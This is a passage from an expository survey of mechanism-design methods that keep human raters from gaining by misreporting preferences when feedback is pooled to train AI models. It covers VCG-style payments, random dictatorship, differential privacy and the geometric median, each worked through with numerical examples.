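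If Ana's true opinion is t, her total cost is her own distance plus her payment:

d(t, x) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ d(Pⱼ, x) − (a term that her report can't change)

The first two parts are the total distance that the rule would minimize if she reported t, so she does best by reporting honestly. Park and colleagues also show that every rule in their family with a finite α minimizes a suitable measure of distance, so the developer can keep its chosen rule and add the matching payments.

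The same idea works for Ana and Ben, who want formality levels of 6 and 4. Averaging their reports minimizes the total squared distance.

| Ana reports | Result | Her squared distance | Her payment | Her total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (the truth) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Reporting 8 still gets her the model she wants, but the payment now outweighs the benefit.

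Park and colleagues suggest that a government agency could collect the charges as taxes, or that a large AI company could build them into raters' pay. A company could subtract each charge from a fixed wage without changing anyone's incentives. Unpaid users would be harder to charge, since few would pay to give feedback. The charges also fall mostly on people with unusual tastes. If nine raters want a level of 0 and Ana wants 1, she pays 0.09 for reporting honestly, 81 times what each of the others pays. The developer also has to know how much money a given improvement in the model is worth to each rater. If Ana cares much more about formality than the developer assumes, the charge is too small to stop her from exaggerating.

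### Voting on each question

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe rules that need no payments. They treat a model's work as a series of choices between two responses. For each choice, the developer infers from each rater's reported reward which response she prefers and counts that as her vote. The rule must follow a unanimous vote, and a vote for a response must never make that response less likely. Majority rule meets these conditions, as does random dictatorship, which draws a rater at random for each question and gives the response she prefers.

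All such rules are strategyproof. A rater's welfare is a sum over questions, and her vote on one question affects only that question's term, so she does best by voting honestly on each. She does this for every question by reporting her reward honestly. Exaggerating has no effect, because the rule ignores how strongly she prefers a response.

In a random dictatorship, the developer can give raters different chances of being drawn, as long as it sets those chances before anyone reports. If the chances depend on declared groups, a rater can raise her own chance by claiming to belong to a small group. The developer also doesn't need to run the lottery for every question. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one model can give every rater the same expected welfare as the lottery, exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

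Ordinary pooled RLHF can come close to this. If every rater always picks the response she prefers, and training and use involve the same questions, the pooled model gives each rater the same welfare as a random draw among the people who labeled each question, so it is strategyproof. But if raters' choices are noisy, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the pooled model also responds to how consistently each rater chooses. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when each rater's chance of labeling is the same for every question, she can always gain by exaggerating more, so she has no best report. Ana's earlier trick of picking the formal answer every time is an example of such exaggeration.

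These strategyproof rules are consistent with the 1/k bound, which concerns questions with many possible answers. Random dictatorship is strategyproof for those questions too, and it achieves the bound. Each of the k raters has a 1/k chance of getting her favorite answer, so if rewards are never negative, her expected reward is at least 1/k of the most any policy could give her. The expected total reward is therefore at least 1/k of the best possible total.

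Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a harsher conclusion, that random dictatorship can lose almost all the achievable welfare even when each question has two responses. Their conclusion differs because they measure welfare as the improvement over a coin toss. Suppose Ana gets a reward of 10 from the first response and nothing from the second, while nine other raters each get 1 from the second and nothing from the first.

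| How the developer chooses | Expected total reward | Improvement over a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 10 | 0.5 |
| Coin toss | 9.5 | 0 |
| Random dictatorship | 9.1 | −0.4 |
| Majority rule | 9 | −0.5 |

Random dictatorship achieves 91 percent of the best total here, which is less than a coin toss achieves. It prevents exaggeration by ignoring the strength of preferences, but this also means that Ana's strong preference counts no more than anyone else's weak one.

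Such cases may be rare in practice. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted preferences to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. The chatbot data came from 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset. In all four domains, random dictatorship lost a limited share of the best possible total, and it lost less where majorities were larger.

In the chatbot data, some people still did worse than they would have with a coin toss, including when the model maximized total welfare. The researchers show that a developer can prevent this by setting a minimum welfare for each person, though doing so lowers the average somewhat. But a minimum calculated from reported preferences can give people a new reason to misreport. Maximizing the reward of the worst-off person is a special case of this approach, and Ana could manipulate that rule by pretending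 to dislike brevity.

### Matching the population from pooled data

Random dictatorship requires knowing each rater's favorite answer, which pooled comparisons don't reveal when there are more than two answers. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Raters then split 50–50 on every pair. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and the other half rank them C, A, B. The pooled data are identical, even though B is nobody's favorite in the first population and half the raters' favorite in the second.

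In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) match each answer's probability to the share of raters whose favorite it is, as closely as they can without knowing who made which comparison. For each answer, they find the lowest share of raters who prefer it in any head-to-head comparison. The share whose favorite it is can't be higher. They give each answer a probability proportional to its lowest share.

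Suppose 40 percent of raters rank three styles, from best to worst, as formal, casual, playful. Another 40 percent rank them casual, formal, playful, and the remaining 20 percent rank them playful, casual, formal. The raters who like formal best could falsely rank casual last.

| Style | Lowest share, honest | Probability, honest | Lowest share after the misreport | Probability after the misreport |
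|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 40% | 33% | 40% | 40% |
| Casual | 60% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Playful | 20% | 17% | 20% | 20% |

The misreport makes formal answers more common. The group benefits if it values casual answers less than two-thirds as much as formal ones, with playful answers worth nothing. So the method isn't strategyproof, and Kim and colleagues don't intend it to be. They instead limit how far a group can become overrepresented. If a group makes up a share w of the raters and its favorite has a lowest share of u, then by misreporting it can give that favorite a probability of at most

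u / (u + 1 − w) ≤ (w + 1)/2

In the example, the first expression equals 40 percent, which is exactly what the group achieves. The second equals 70 percent, so the simpler limit can be loose. For a group with 10 percent of the raters, the simpler limit is 55 percent, which still leaves room for a large gain.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. They compared it with unpenalized RLHF, which always picks one movie, and with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons. When one group misreported, the probability of its favorite movie rose by 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF and by 1.2 points under NLHF. Under a version of the new method that slightly favors popular movies, it rose by 0.09 points.

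However, people preferred the original version's recommendations to randomly chosen movies 60 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for RLHF's. A policy that represents every group has to recommend many movies that most people don't want.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* also uses pooled data but produces a set of reward models. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of models that score one answer higher matches the share of people who prefer it. If 70 percent of annotators prefer the formal answer, models with 70 percent of the total weight should score it higher. A number of models proportional to 1/ε is enough to keep the average squared error below ε, regardless of the number of annotators.

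The paper assumes that raters are honest, but their incentives depend on how the developer uses the set of models. The paper describes several options. If the developer draws a model at random for each request, the process works much like a random dictatorship when a question has two answers, and a rater gains nothing by voting against her preference. With more answers, many different sets fit the same data, so a false comparison could change which set the developer finds. If users choose a model from the set, raters may misreport to change which models are available, as they can with learned groups. If the developer merges the models' answers into one consensus statement, the developer needs another aggregation rule, which raters may also be able to manipulate.

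The developer can also remove models that disagree with most people. The paper proves that this need not ruin the calibration, because extreme outliers can carry only a limited share of the total weight. Removing these models might discourage exaggeration, since people whose views look too extreme could lose all their influence. But it would also give people with unusual views a reason to understate those views.

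### What separate estimates add

The protections differ in how much the developer needs to know about individual raters.

| Approach | What the developer needs | Protection against misreports | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median weights | Each rater's weights | The possible gain shrinks with more comparisons | Features must not compete |
| Payments | Each rater's opinion | Truth is best | Raters with unusual tastes pay the most |
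| Majority vote on each question | Each rater's preferred response | Truth is best | Strong preferences count no more than weak ones |
| Proportional policy | Pooled comparisons | A limit on how often a group's favorite appears | Unpopular answers appear often |
| Calibrated set | Pooled comparisons | None proved | Incentives depend on how the developer uses the set |

Personal rewards are therefore useful even when nobody gets a personal model. With a separate estimate for each rater, a developer can take the median rater's weight, work out how much worse off one person's report made the others, and stop someone who submits 1,000 comparisons from counting more than someone who submits ten. A developer who has only anonymous comparisons can't do any of these things.

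The developer can also rescale the rewards so that nobody gains influence by claiming stronger preferences overall. In the example with the rhyming answer, Ana won by claiming a weight of 9 when the others' weights were 1. If the developer rescales every rater's weights to the same length, her claim counts no more than any other rater's, and the accurate answer wins by a wide margin.

Rescaling doesn't stop Ana from misstating how she weighs one feature against another. In the first example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, her true weights on formality and brevity are (1, 0), and she claims (1, −1). Rescaled to length 1, her claim becomes (0.71, −0.71). Added to Ben's honest weights of (0, 1), it gives answer A a score of 0.50 and answer B a score of 0.53, so her misreport still works. Rescaling also erases honest differences in how much people care, so a rater who barely minds how the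 assistant writes gets as much influence as one who depends on it for work.

### Personalizing some matters and not others

A developer doesn't have to choose between a personal model and a common one for everything. It could let each user's feedback set her assistant's style while using one rule for how every assistant describes a disputed border. Suppose Ana's satisfaction is the sum of what she gets from each:

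U = U_style(her style report) + U_border(her border report, others' border reports)

If an honest report maximizes each term, it also maximizes the sum. A developer could therefore combine a strategyproof private style model with a majority vote between two descriptions of the border, and the result would be strategyproof. If the developer replaced the majority vote with a rule that rewards exaggeration, Ana would exaggerate about the border but still have no reason to lie about style.

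This separation fails if the same comparisons serve both purposes. Suppose Ana compares a formal answer that describes the border neutrally with a casual one that uses her side's terms. She prefers the formal answer. But if her private style model already has plenty of data, one false choice barely affects it, so she may pick the casual answer to influence the description that everyone gets. To avoid this, the developer can use pairs that differ only in style for the private model and, for the common rule, pairs that differ only in how they describe the border.

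Her preference on one matter may also depend on the outcome of the other. For example, she may want long answers about the border only if they use her side's terms, so she can't say what length she prefers until she knows which description won. The developer can hold the vote first and ask about length afterward. She can then value each description by how much she would like it at the length she would choose for it, and answering honestly is best for her at both stages.

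A shared limit on personal settings, such as a cap on answer length, gives raters a reason to misreport if their reports can change it. If the developer caps everyone's answers at the average length that raters request, a rater who wants longer answers can raise the cap by overstating her request. The developer can remove this incentive by setting the cap before asking raters what length they want.

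## Limiting one rater's influence on what is shared

A developer can set a length cap before collecting any feedback, but a shared component has to be learned from someone's feedback. That feedback can come from raters other than the one whose model the component supports, and there are ways to limit how much any one rater can change the component. Whether a rater then does best by reporting honestly also depends on how the system builds her own model.

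### Leaving out her own data

The developer could build each rater's model on a component learned from all the other raters. Retraining that component for every rater would take a lot of compute, so the developer could instead split the raters into two halves and build each half's models on a component learned from the other half.

In the earlier ten-rater example with a = 0.5, each rater's model is halfway between that rater's report and the average. Ana wants a formality level of 1 and the other nine want 0. If the average leaves out her report, it is 0, and reporting 1 honestly gets her a model at 0.5. To get a model at 1, she has to report 2, slightly more than the 1.82 she needed when the average included her report.

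A rater's influence on the shared component and its effect on her own model are separate causes of misreporting. Leaving her data out of the shared component removes only the first. That is enough when the system gives her whichever available model is best according to her report. In the earlier example, the two styles are set half a point above and below the average, and Ana wants 6. If the styles offered to her depend only on the other rater's report of 4, they are 4.5 and 3.5, and she gets the better one, 4.5, by reporting honestly.

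This leaves her worse off, since she got 5.5 by reporting honestly when her own report counted. In a large group, most raters would hardly notice the difference, but a rater with rare tastes might. If only Ana cares about citations, a component learned from other people may not account for them.

The other raters get no protection either. Ana's report of 2 still counts toward the averages used for the other nine and raises their models to 0.11, so an activist who wants to change other people's assistants has much the same opportunity as before.

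### Differential privacy

Computer scientists have a stronger way to limit one person's influence, which they developed to protect privacy. A training method M that involves some randomness is (ε, δ)-*differentially private* if

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

for every set S of possible results and every two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data. Here ε measures privacy, not the gain from a misreport. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0, a result that has a 10 percent chance if Ana is honest has at most a 10.5 percent chance if she lies. Developers usually achieve this by adding random noise during training.

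A personal model that met this condition would barely respond to the rater's own feedback, so it wouldn't be useful. *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2013) introduced a weaker condition, *joint differential privacy*, which applies the inequality only to what the other raters receive. Under joint differential privacy, the other raters would learn little about Ana's data even if they all compared their models.

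*Private Matchings and Allocations* (Hsu, Huang and colleagues, 2013) proves the billboard lemma, which gives a simple way to achieve joint differential privacy. Suppose a differentially private method posts a message that everyone can read, and each person's result depends only on that message and her own data. Then the results are jointly differentially private, with the same ε and δ. If Ana changes her data, other people's results can change only through the message, and differential privacy limits how much the message can change. In the paper's main example, the message is a history of prices, from which each buyer works out which good she gets. In a personalized reward model, the message would be the shared component, and the system would fit each rater's private parameters to her own comparisons.

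### What a misreport can still gain

The lemma leads to a limit on Ana's gain, derived here for utilities between 0 and 1. Let h be the shared component, and let v(h) be the most she could get from any personal model built on h. Suppose the system always gives her the model on h that her report ranks highest. If she is honest, she gets v(h). If she lies, she gets at most v(h), but her lie can also change which h training produces. Differential privacy limits that change:

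average of v(h) if she lies ≤ e^ε · (average of v(h) if she is honest) + δ

Since v(h) never exceeds 1, she can gain at most e^ε − 1 + δ by misreporting. With ε = 0.05 and a negligible δ, this bound is about 0.051. It holds whatever the other raters report, so the method is approximately strategyproof, as Kleine Buening and colleagues define the term.

The derivation fails if the personal model is not the rater's reported favorite given the shared component. In the ten-rater example, Ana gained by reporting 2 even when she had no influence on the average she faced (ε = 0). If the system gives each rater a model within α of her reported favorite, the limit becomes α + e^ε − 1 + δ, and strong shrinkage makes α large.

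The same condition appears in research on games. Kearns and colleagues credit Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar with observing in 2007 that differentially private methods are approximately truthful, but add that this doesn't hold under joint differential privacy unless the method computes an equilibrium. In their model, people can refuse to take part but can't lie. *Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games* (Cummings, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) uses a version that allows lying, and honesty is still an approximate equilibrium.

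This kind of privacy is still needed when there are many raters. Kearns and colleagues give an example in which each person has little effect on anyone else's enjoyment but can have a large effect on the algorithm. In a numerical version, 500 people prefer the mountains, 499 prefer the beach, and everyone likes company. The algorithm sends everyone to the minority's choice, the beach, where a mountain lover gets a payoff of 5. If she claims to prefer the beach, the mountains become the minority's choice and she gets 10. A reward model that keeps or drops a whole dimension at some threshold could give one rater similar power. Adding noise to the count would make any one report unlikely to decide the outcome.

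Joint differential privacy also limits what activists can gain by misreporting. If Ana's utility depends only on other people's models, she can gain at most e^ε − 1 + δ from one misreport. The protection weakens if she controls several accounts, because k accounts together have a privacy parameter of kε. At ε = 0.05, 14 accounts are enough to raise the limit above 1, where it no longer restricts her gain.

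### The cost in accuracy

*Private Model Personalization Revisited* (Snedeker, Zhou and Bassily, 2025) shows how to train such a system. In each round, a server sends the current shared component to every user. Each user's device fits her private parameters to some of her data, then uses other data to propose a change to the shared component. The server limits the size of each proposed change, averages the changes and adds random noise. At the end, each device fits the final private parameters to data it has held back, with no noise and no penalty. This step gives each user the model that best fits her reported data, as the incentive argument requires.

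With N users, n examples from each, d features and k shared dimensions, the extra prediction error is roughly

d²k/(N²ε²) + d/(N·n) + k/n

leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor that depends on how varied users' tastes are. The first term is the cost of privacy. It falls quickly as users join, but it is large to begin with. The table uses the earlier example of 4,096 features and eight shared dimensions, and shows roughly how many raters would bring that term down to 0.01.

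| ε | Most a misreport can gain | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 11.6 million |
| 0.05 | 0.051 | 2.3 million |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 1.2 million |
| 0.5 | 0.649 | 230,000 |

Snedeker and colleagues tested values of ε from 1 to 8 on synthetic data. These values may protect privacy adequately, but they do little to discourage misreporting. At ε = 1, the bound on a rater's gain from misreporting, e^ε − 1, is already 1.7. A tighter bound, 1 − e^−ε, is still 0.63 at ε = 1 and more than 0.99 at ε = 8.

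The method is also designed for numerical ratings and squared error. Snedeker and colleagues describe efficient private training with other losses, including the Bradley–Terry model's logistic loss, as an open problem. Their method for yes-or-no labels has a privacy cost that doesn't depend on the number of features, but it has to search an enormous set of candidate components.

Their guarantee extends to newcomers because, as *Privacy in Metalearning and Multitask Learning* (2024) explains, a private component would have had almost the same distribution if the newcomer's data had been included. For the same reason, a differentially private component is close to one trained without a given rater's data, but the developer has to train only one component instead of one for each rater. *Learning across Data Owners with Joint Differential Privacy* (2023) and *Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy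 Tradeoffs in Federated Learning* (2022) use the same division between a public message and private fitting.

### When one rater supplies many comparisons

A developer must decide whether to protect each comparison or each rater. *Optimal Differentially Private Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Cai, Chakraborty and Wang, 2025) studies both. If the method protects single comparisons with ε = 0.05 and a rater falsifies 20 of them, the combined ε is 1, and the limit on her gain is almost useless. To protect all L of a rater's comparisons at once, the developer must add about L times as much noise.

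Cai and colleagues calculate the cost of protecting whole people when everyone's choices follow one Bradley–Terry model. With N raters, n items and a fixed number of comparisons per rater, the largest error in any item's score is about

√( n·ln(n)/N ) + n·ln(n)/(N·ε)

and no private method can do better by more than a constant factor. The first term is ordinary sampling error. With 100 items, 10,000 raters and ε = 0.05, the privacy term is about four times as large as the sampling term, if we ignore constants. With a million raters it is less than half as large.

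Privacy results that protect only single labels can understate how much accuracy is lost by limiting a rater's total influence. *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (2024) finds that with a large enough dataset, privacy doesn't slow the rate at which errors shrink. But its guarantee covers a change to only one label, and a strategic rater can change every label she gives.

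### Averages that one rater can't drag away

A developer can also limit a rater's influence without adding noise by replacing the average with the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a tug-of-war in which each rater pulls the result toward her report with the same force, however far away it is. A single rater can move an average anywhere she likes, but no minority of raters can do this to the geometric median. The unsquared penalty that defeated the attacker in the digit experiment works this way because it places the shared model at the geometric median of the personal models.

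In one dimension, the geometric median is the ordinary median. In the ten-rater example, it stays at 0 whatever Ana reports, so she can't affect anyone else's model. She still exaggerates if the median pulls her own model toward 0.

| What pulls on each rater's model | Ana gets if honest | Report that gets her 1 | Each other rater then gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all reports | 0.55 | 1.82 | 0.09 |
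| Average of everyone else's reports | 0.50 | 2 | 0.11 |
| Median, with a squared penalty | 0.50 | 2 | 0 |
| Median, with an unsquared penalty | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0 |

The last row assumes ten comparisons per rater and λ = 10, as before. The unsquared penalty subtracts a fixed 0.5 from her report instead of halving it, so she adds 0.5 to compensate.

A rater can also gain by misreporting under the geometric median itself when there are two or more dimensions. Suppose three raters choose levels of formality and detail for one assistant. Ben wants 0 for both, Cleo wants extremely high formality and 0 detail, and Ana wants 0 formality and a detail level of 6.

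| Ana reports (formality, detail) | Result | Distance from what she wants |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 6), the truth | (1.73, 3) | 3.46 |
| (0, 9) | (2.60, 4.5) | 3.00 |

Overstating how much detail she wants brings the result closer to her ideal, although it also makes the assistant more formal. If she reports honestly, the result is about 15 percent further from her ideal than if she overstates. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this ratio of distances can be arbitrarily large in other configurations, so by their measure the geometric median is not even approximately strategyproof in general.

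It does better in large groups. If the other raters' reports come from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions, then with high probability the ratio stays below a fixed limit that depends on how polarized the reports are. When the result is four times as easy to move in one direction as in another, the limit allows an honest rater to end up at least 25 percent further from what she wants than if she had misreported. When it is 100 times as easy, the limit allows at least 405 percent. But one rater can move the result less as the group grows, so a large ratio may mean a tiny improvement for someone who was already close to what she wanted.

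El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that a rater can gain much from misreporting only if her ideal lies in a very precise place. They also warn of a vicious cycle. A strategic rater does best by moving her report toward the directions in which others disagree most, which polarizes the reports further and gives the next rater more reason to do the same. Stretching the space so that raters pull less strongly in polarized directions could remove the motive to misreport in large groups, but nobody has a general way to find the right amount of stretching.

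Taking the median of each dimension separately gives better protection against misreports, but it can produce weights that don't add up to 1, as systems such as *LoRe* require. If three raters each put all their weight on a different basic reward function, the median weight on every function is 0, whereas the geometric median gives each function a weight of one third.

### Worse data for those who differ

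Another approach makes the quality of what a participant receives depend on what she reports. Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation*, apply it to organizations that all want to estimate the same number and have to pay for data. Suppose each sample costs 1 and has a variance of 100. An organization working alone does best by collecting ten samples, for an expected squared error of 10 and a cost of 10. If 100 organizations collect one sample each and share them, each has an expected squared error of 1 and a cost of 1.

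But a firm that expects the others to contribute can save money by collecting nothing. If the system requires a contribution, the firm can make up data, take everyone else's and ignore its own. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues divide the other firms' data into two parts. The firm gets one part intact and the other with noise added. The system adds more noise if the firm's submission looks different from the intact part. Each firm then does best by collecting enough data and submitting it honestly, as long as the others do the same. The firms' errors and costs add up to at most twice the lowest possible total. In the example, that is at most 400, compared with 2,000 if they all work alone.

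Clinton, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents*, extend the idea to participants whose costs of collecting each kind of data differ, such as hospitals that see different kinds of patients. The participants all want to estimate the same numbers, so honest submissions should still resemble each other. Clinton and colleagues also prove that no nontrivial mechanism of this kind can make honesty the best strategy regardless of what others do. If everyone else submits false data, an honest submission may look suspicious because it differs from the rest.

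These methods depend on a common answer, which preferences lack. Suppose a developer gives raters a noisier shared component the further their reports are from everyone else's. Ana honestly reports 1 when the others report 0, so she gets a worse component than they do. If she can fit her private parameters on her own device, she does better by submitting 0 to the server and keeping her real comparisons for the private fit. A rater often knows what most people prefer, whereas a firm would find it hard to imitate data it hasn't seen. The mechanism would therefore give Ana a reason to hide her tastes, and the shared component would not reflect them.

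Payments based on agreement have a similar problem. In *Truthful Linear Regression*, Cummings, Ioannidis and Ligett (2018) estimate a model from everyone else's data, use it to predict a participant's answer, and compare this with the prediction her own report implies. Her payment falls with the square of the gap. The method allows for differences that follow from known characteristics, so if lawyers generally prefer formal answers, a lawyer loses nothing by saying she does too. But it assumes that one model describes everybody apart from random noise, so a rater whose tastes the model can't explain would lose money by reporting them honestly.

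These methods are better suited to comparisons that depend on a fact, such as which answer correctly names the South African president. Raters who check should agree, so a report that differs from the rest is some evidence of carelessness or fabrication. The developer would still have to decide which disagreements are factual, and in a border dispute both sides may claim that their answer is a matter of fact.
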